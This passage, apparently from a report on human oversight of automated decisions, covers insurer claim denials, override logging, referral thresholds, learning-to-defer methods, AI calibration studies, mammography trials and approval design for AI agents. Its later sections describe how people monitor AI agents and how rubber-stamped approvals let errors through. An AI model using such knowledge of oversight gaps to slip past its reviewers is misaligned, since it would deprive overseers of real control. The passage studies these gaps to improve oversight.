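Solozobov suggests watching for shifts in override rates, decision times and the model's input data, which is useful even when nobody knows the right answers. If the typical review in the benefits office fell from nine minutes to two in the month after a software update, a supervisor would have good reason to ask why. The caseworkers may have stopped reading, or the new screen may show the important documents first.

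### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor describes the procedure in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

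Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Records seldom show whether this happened as clearly as these do. Nobody can examine a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and a log field recording whether the file was displayed would have shown that the doctors never opened it.

The review times don't show that the denials were wrong. The software may have compared simple claims with clear rules and been right about most of them. That would be a reason to let the software decide openly, with its error rate on record, but the doctors' signatures would still add nothing. Patients were also poorly placed to reveal any mistakes. According to Becker's, the process may save Cigna millions of dollars a year when members don't appeal.

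### Acceptance rates in Spain and Poland

Police followed VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence tool, in 95 per cent of cases. If the system were wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the officers who departed from it could have caught between none and half of its errors. The rate also combines two kinds of override. Raising the assessed risk may use up police time that another woman needed, while lowering it may leave a woman without protection. A useful log would count the two separately and link each override to its outcome.

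In Poland, a trainer had warned advisers against correcting the categories that an algorithm assigned to job seekers. The low override rate therefore reflected both what advisers thought of the algorithm and how willing they were to explain a correction. Nobody can separate the two afterwards, because an adviser who disagreed but kept quiet left the same record as one who agreed.

### A tool that asks for reasons only to reject

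The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and suggests which action staff might consider next for a person. A member of staff then accepts or rejects the suggestion. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials and other documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* cites documents showing that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop staff with heavy backlogs from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

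The Home Office's answer appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of the information requests. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It said its user guides encourage staff to reject any recommendation they consider wrong for the case. It added that accepting a recommendation has no automatic effect, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office also denied that the tool decides whether to grant an application or bail, and said it only helps staff choose which case to work on next.

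This answer is partly persuasive. If accepting a recommendation leads to further work, rejecting it isn't always harder. It is also sensible to ask staff why they reject a recommendation, since the people who maintain the rules need to know where the rules go wrong. But encouragement in a user guide doesn't remove the extra step from the form. The annual checks that the Home Office described, which take a random sample of data from a feature or rule, may find a faulty rule but wouldn't show whether staff notice one.

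Requiring a reason only for overrides also leaves a gap in the log. A migrant wrongly selected for enforcement would want to know why an official agreed with the software, but officials don't have to record a reason for agreeing. The benefits office could avoid this gap by basing the requirement on harm to the claimant, so that caseworkers write a reason for every stopped payment, whether they agree with the software or override it.

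The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool and let it withhold the remaining details, on the ground that they could help people evade immigration controls. That ruling concerned freedom of information and didn't settle whether the human review is adequate. Privacy International made a formal complaint about the review on 18 August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the features of the form as "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny.

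The complaint also covers a related tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum period before the person can move to a device that isn't fitted to the body. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used this tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. Judging scrutiny from that rate would also require knowing how many officials did the reviews and how long each review took. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still described IPIC as opaque.

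### What record-keeping does to the people who keep the records

In 1993 Philip Agre used the word *capture* for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues apply the idea to the records that organisations keep to answer for their algorithms. They use the term *accountability capture* when the need for a record changes the work it is supposed to describe.

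Their example is office attendance. Employers that require it often count how many times each person taps a card at the door. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon then redefined a visit as at least two hours. The same could easily happen in a benefits office that required five minutes per claim. Caseworkers would open a file, answer their email until the time was up and approve the recommendation, so the time field would no longer measure how long they spent reading.

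To see how common such effects are, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Of their organisations, 87 per cent recorded information about the system automatically, and 47 per cent still kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. One said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

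Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some staff "became less active with their work", and others "became depressed and less focused". One respondent thought that people who were less comfortable with technology tended to avoid the records, which has more to do with training than with protest. Chappidi and colleagues also list quieter forms of resistance, such as delaying an entry, choosing a sympathetic category for an event, or avoiding tasks that leave a record. For example, a caseworker could leave a doubtful claim for a colleague.

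The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. The 23 per cent figure counts people who had heard of resistance, so it doesn't measure how many employees resist. The figure is still hard to dismiss, because neither a survey of colleagues nor the log will capture people who conceal their resistance.

Reasons are especially easy to distort. A caseworker who knows that an auditor will read her reason may write the one that is easiest to defend. She might think that a family is in trouble and deserves another month, but record that the documents are incomplete. If many entries contain the same phrase, staff may be pasting it in. The office could check a sample of entries for reasons that name a particular fact in the file, but once caseworkers learn of the check, some will paste in a fact as well.

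A detailed log also records how its authors work. The fields that show whether a caseworker read the letter also show when she took a break and how fast she works compared with her colleagues. The office introduced these fields to protect households, but a manager could use them to decide whom to dismiss. Only 18 per cent of respondents saw data reuse as a concern for their own record-keeping, perhaps because their organisations have good safeguards or because few have thought about it. The log also exposes claimants, because the office has to record a disabled person's circumstances to prove that it considered them.

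More recording therefore doesn't always give better evidence. Sixteen per cent of respondents said their organisations had found problems in their records, including missing details and irrelevant or excessive information. The office can reduce caseworkers' incentive to write for the auditor by separating the people who study the log from those who decide pay and promotion, but this helps only if caseworkers believe the two groups are separate.

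### Why a complete log can still fall short

Suppose the benefits office has filled in every field honestly and protected the log from tampering. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a test of what such a log can establish. No analysis of a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events if the same entries could appear whichever answer is true.

One of Janssen's questions is whether a person was able to intervene. In the redundancy case, the caseworker decided at 10:31 to continue the allowance. If the office had sent that day's payment file to the bank at 10:00, the log would show a successful override, but the family would still have gone without its money. To show whether she was able to intervene, the log must also record her deadline for acting and whether her account had the authority to continue a payment that morning.

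Janssen argues that a record must have two features. The first is a label that links a technical event to a legal category, such as a note that "status 7" in the payment system means the office stopped a benefit. The second is the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether the caseworker's authority was valid when she used it. A tamper-proof log can lack both, and the EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't clearly require either.

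These features are necessary but not sufficient. Janssen says they make a log legible but don't guarantee that it is truthful, because people can still label events falsely or leave some out. Janssen plans to test the theory by giving three groups of experts the same cases with different kinds of log. If the experts do as well with a plain list of events, the theory is wrong or trivial. Janssen has not reported any results.

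Even Janssen's richer log can't show whether a review was genuine. Imagine two caseworkers who each keep a file open for nine minutes, look at the same three documents, accept the recommendation to stop a family's allowance and write "income above the limit". One compared the payroll record with the bank statement, while the other took a phone call, but their entries match in every field. Solozobov, whose schema includes a section for human overrides, concedes that such records can't distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one.

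Whether oversight works in general is a statistical question, a kind Janssen leaves out. It concerns how often caseworkers would notice errors across many claims, including errors that haven't happened yet. To learn this, the office has to do more than record its normal work. For example, it could plant wrong recommendations or reinvestigate a random sample. Ordinary outcomes aren't enough because of the selective labels problem.

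A log of individual decisions can also miss the error that matters most. A perfect entry for each Robodebt notice would have shown the yearly income, the division by 26, the resulting debt and the date of the letter. An auditor who repeated the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. The evidence against the scheme was in the 2014 legal advice, which would not have appeared in an entry about an individual debt.

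## Which decisions to automate and which to refer to a person

An office can let software settle the claims it handles reliably and refer the rest to a caseworker. With fewer claims to review, the caseworker has time to phone a household or look for a missing letter. Choosing which claims to refer is difficult because the choice usually depends on the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

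### A rule for referring a case

For a claim on which the software has a decision ready, let *p* be the estimated probability that this decision is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead. Let *c* be the cost of a review and *h* the caseworker's own error rate. Letting the software decide has an expected cost of *pL*. Referring the claim costs *c* + *hL*, because the office pays for the review and the caseworker may still get it wrong. The office should refer the claim if

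*pL* > *c* + *hL*,

or, dividing both sides by *L*, if

*p* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

If an error costs 500 euros, a review costs 10 euros and the caseworker is wrong 3 per cent of the time, the threshold for referral is 0.03 + 10/500, or 5 per cent. For a claim with *p* at 8 per cent, the software's decision has an expected cost of 40 euros and a referral costs 25 euros, so the caseworker should decide. At 4 per cent, the costs are 20 and 25 euros, so the software should decide.

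A larger loss lowers the threshold. The benefits office values the loss from a wrongful stop at 2,400 euros, which puts the threshold at about 3.4 per cent. But the threshold never falls below the caseworker's error rate, so the software decides any claim on which it is less likely to be wrong than she is, however much is at stake. Anyone who wants a person to decide the most serious cases therefore has to argue that people make fewer mistakes on them, or give a reason other than accuracy, such as a family's chance to be heard.

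The value of *h* needs care. Referred claims are harder than average, so a caseworker who errs on 3 per cent of all claims might err on 12 per cent of these, which would raise the 5 per cent threshold to 14. Her error rate also depends on whether she judges the claim afresh or checks a recommendation. If she overrides 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of correct ones, adding the cost of review to the break-even rule gives

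0.40*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) > 0.02,

so it is worth sending her a claim only when *p* is above about 16 per cent.

The cost *c* includes the harm from delay as well as wages, such as when a referred family waits three weeks for its first payment. If more claims pass the threshold than the caseworkers have time to review, they should start with those where (*p* − *h*)*L* is largest, because reviewing those prevents the most harm.

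### Learning to defer

Using a single threshold assumes that the caseworker is equally reliable on every claim. *Learning to defer* is a way of training software without that assumption. The software either decides a case or passes it to a person, and training penalises it for its own errors when it decides and for the person's errors when it passes. Which cases it passes therefore depends on where the person does better as well as on where the software is unsure.

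For example, the benefits software might be wrong on 20 per cent of claims from separated couples and 10 per cent of claims from seasonal workers, while the caseworker is wrong on 25 per cent of the couples' claims and 2 per cent of the seasonal workers'. If the office refers every group for which the software's error rate is above 5 per cent, it refers both. If it instead compares the software's error rates with the caseworker's actual ones, it refers only the seasonal workers, because she would do worse than the software on the couples.

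David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) and found that it could make the combined decisions more accurate or fairer even when the person was biased. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated referral to the person as one more answer the software can give. They proved that, with enough data, their training method finds the best division of cases between the software and the person.

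That data is hard to get because the office needs to know both how its caseworkers decided each kind of claim and whether they were right, which the selective labels problem often hides. The records also go out of date. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or become more deferential. In either case, a system trained on their first-year decisions would have used outdated error rates to divide the second year's scans between the AI and the radiologists.

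### When the software misjudges its own uncertainty

The rule also fails if *p* is wrong. Suppose the software estimates a 2 per cent chance of error on each of 1,000 claims but is wrong on 10 per cent of them. With a 5 per cent threshold, the office automates them all and loses 50,000 euros to 100 errors. Referring them would have cost 25,000 euros, made up of 10,000 for the reviews and 15,000 for the caseworkers' mistakes, so the underestimate costs the office an extra 25,000 euros. Overestimating *p* also wastes money, because caseworkers then review claims that the software had right.

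An office can correct error estimates that are consistently too low. Staff investigate a random sample of the automated claims, and if they find that 10 per cent of the decisions marked as having a 2 per cent chance of error are wrong, the office treats that estimate as 10 per cent from then on. This doesn't help if the software reports the same confidence for its right and wrong decisions, because then no threshold can separate them.

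Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review such differences can add in *READY or Not*. They gave 16 AI agents 750 questions about patients' hospital records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers accepted verdicts with confidence above a threshold and counted the rest as referred to a clinician. They set each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

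If an agent keeps a share *k* of the cases and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewers get a share *r* of the others right, the overall accuracy is

*ka* + (1 − *k*)*r*.

Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, but one needed a third more review to meet a target of 76 per cent:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
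| Accuracy on the cases the agent kept | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated overall accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Reviewer accuracy needed to meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes than GPT-5.4's. If someone picked one of Sonnet 5's correct verdicts and one of its wrong ones at random, the correct one would have the higher confidence about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4. If confidence were no guide at all, the figure would be 50 per cent. Across the 16 agents, this measure was almost unrelated to accuracy, so an office that chose its software by accuracy alone would learn little about how much review the software would need.

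The exact gap between 39.2 and 29.6 per cent is less reliable. The researchers added a safety margin of five percentage points, and an agent that uses only a few confidence levels has only a few possible thresholds, so the two systems overshot the target by different amounts. In another equally accurate pair, Qwen-3.7-Plus's confidence was more informative than MiniMax-M3's, but it needed a person to review 61.9 per cent of cases, against 33.9 per cent for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

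No clinician reviewed the referred cases either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, which may be optimistic because the referred cases are the ones that were hard for the agent. If reviewers were right only 75 per cent of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target under the same threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. The target is also low for a benefits office, which could hardly accept wrong decisions on nearly a quarter of its claims.

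### Radiologists who share the reading with software

*Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists and software should judge the same case or different ones. Radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement and treated them as independent evidence although they came from the same image. If both judgements rest on the same shadow, for example, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than a separate sign of disease would.

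Given these mistakes, the researchers found it best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. That advice would change if training or a better display corrected the mistakes. A trial described by Sánchez found a similar loss when physicians used AI on written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92.

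In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI support. The trial also used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software scored every examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. Because at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram, MASAI does not test whether software should decide any cases alone.

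Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect but doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
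| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the margin of error runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The upper end is just within the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided to tolerate. The higher detection rate is better established, and it came without more false alarms. However, radiologists in the AI group also used the software to help them find cancers, so the trial can't separate the benefit of that help from the benefit of dividing the reading. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

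The score also misses some cancers. In the study of different software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent and left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening. But if the software gives a lower score to a visible cancer that one radiologist is likely to miss, no second radiologist will look at it.

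Other studies have tested greater automation. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI alone detected 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists (margin of error 93 to 104 per cent). *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 women in the UK's screening programme. In this model, replacing both human readers with AI was the best value for money. Adding AI to two human readers produced the greatest health gain, but not enough to justify its cost. The modelled gains in accuracy are small and may shrink in routine use. Nearly all the estimated benefit of removing both readers is money saved, about 26 million pounds a year for women invited for the first time.

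### What a probability leaves out

Two decisions with the same *p* can need different treatment, partly because some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A reversible mistake does harm only until someone corrects it. If a wrongful stop harms a family by 40 euros a day, catching it after two days limits the loss to 80 euros, while catching it after 60 days makes it 2,400. With a 10-euro review and a 3 per cent human error rate, the referral threshold would be 15.5 per cent in the first case and 3.4 per cent in the second. An office that finds its errors quickly can therefore automate more. If the family loses its home, the daily figure is no longer a useful measure of the harm.

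*Time available* matters because a referral is useless if the person can't answer before the deadline. A very short deadline also raises *h*, since people make more mistakes when they rush. An office can often gain time by choosing a safe default, such as continuing to pay while a claim waits for review. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) give an example from finance in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*. An AI agent suspects that an email asking for a transfer of 184,000 euros is an impersonation. It recommends holding the payment, a step staff can reverse, and the case goes to a person. Their design refers any high-impact, low-confidence or irreversible action to a person, though they have not tested it in live use.

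A decision's legal effect on a person can override the arithmetic. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the benefits office needs legislation before it lets software stop a payment on its own, even if *p* is 0.1 per cent. Referring some claims to a person doesn't remove this requirement for the rest.

*Novelty* makes *p* less reliable, because the software estimates its errors from past cases. If parliament changes the income limit in January, the software may report high confidence on claims unlike any in its records. The same can happen when an organisation uses software somewhere new. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model already in use in hospitals that ranked patients poorly when researchers tested it independently. An office therefore needs triggers for referring a claim to a person that don't depend on *p*, such as a change in the law, a missing payroll feed or an income figure outside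 the usual range.

These criteria lead to different arrangements for three decisions:

| | Cooling control | Grid switching | Benefit suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Usually, within minutes | The switching, but not a blackout | The stopped payment, but not an eviction |
| Time for review | About five minutes | A day, or a couple of minutes | Weeks, if payments continue meanwhile |
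| Legal effect on a person | Normally none | Normally none | Yes |
| Unfamiliar cases | Settings the plant has rarely tried | Unusual combinations of faults | New rules or family circumstances |
| Suggested division | Software acts within limits; engineers handle alarms | An operator chooses the plans; software may carry out approved emergency steps | Software may continue payments; a caseworker decides every stop |

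Neither design suits every decision on the grid. An operator planning tomorrow's switching has time to compare options, and an error could affect thousands of homes. If a fault leaves only a couple of minutes for the remedy, asking her to approve it may use up most of that time. She could instead approve the remedy in advance, along with the conditions under which the software may use it. A fault that doesn't match those conditions would still go to her, which is a weak safeguard if that fault also leaves the least time to act.

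For benefits, the choice depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes. If software continues payments automatically, some invalid claims go unchecked, and the office puts the cost of each at 600 euros. Reclaiming that money later can also cause hardship, as it did under Robodebt. But continuing a payment by mistake doesn't suddenly leave a family unable to pay its rent, as stopping one can. Staff need only about 20 hours a week to examine every recommended stop, so the office has little reason to automate even those with the highest confidence scores.

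Dividing claims by the software's confidence alone could also be unfair. If its confidence scores are lower for people with irregular earnings, they will wait longer for a decision than people with a monthly salary. The office should compare waiting times as well as errors across groups, and keep paying existing claimants while they wait.

### Agents that ask for approval as they work

AI agents make the division harder because one task can involve dozens of actions, and each is a possible point for approval. If an agent takes 20 steps to process a claim and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of spoiling the result, the chance of a wrong result is

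1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If about 18 per cent of results are wrong and each wrong result loses 500 euros, the expected cost of errors is about 91 euros per case. Approving every step at 10 euros each would cost 200 euros, more than the errors. A single review before the agent sends the letter might cost 40 euros, because there is more to read. If 3 per cent of results were still wrong after the review, the total expected cost would be 55 euros. The saving depends on the agent having done nothing irreversible before the review.

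An agent's work is often hard to undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't recall a message it has sent. The restored agent may even repeat a payment because it has no record of making it. They also examined 95 failed runs and found that the original fault typically entered about 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. This favours checking the plan early as well as the result at the end. The percentages are provisional because an AI system classified the runs and no person checked a sample for agreement.

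*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Before the agent started, the developers set limits, such as a list of files it must not delete, and used it to work out a plan. They reviewed the finished code but rarely watched the agent work. When they noticed the agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop and start again than to correct it.

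Many developers already divided the work by its stakes. For code that belonged to a larger system, one developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But reviewing an agent's changes is tiring, and one developer said that each attempted fix meant reviewing the code again. To save effort, developers often accepted a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The second shortcut is risky, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the defects that tests didn't reveal.

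Interviews can't show how often such shortcuts fail, and these developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, but the design of approval requests probably still matters. In separate interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, users described approving commands without examining them. If an agent asks permission to open each file, its user gets used to clicking "yes" and may not notice when a request is to delete a database. It would be better to let the agent read files freely within set limits and interrupt the user only for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

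Unfamiliar work is harder to supervise than the novelty criterion suggests. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues tended to trust agents more in areas they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Referring an unfamiliar action to the person who started the agent achieves little if that person doesn't understand it either. The request would have to go to a colleague who knows the language, and *c* should include that colleague's time.
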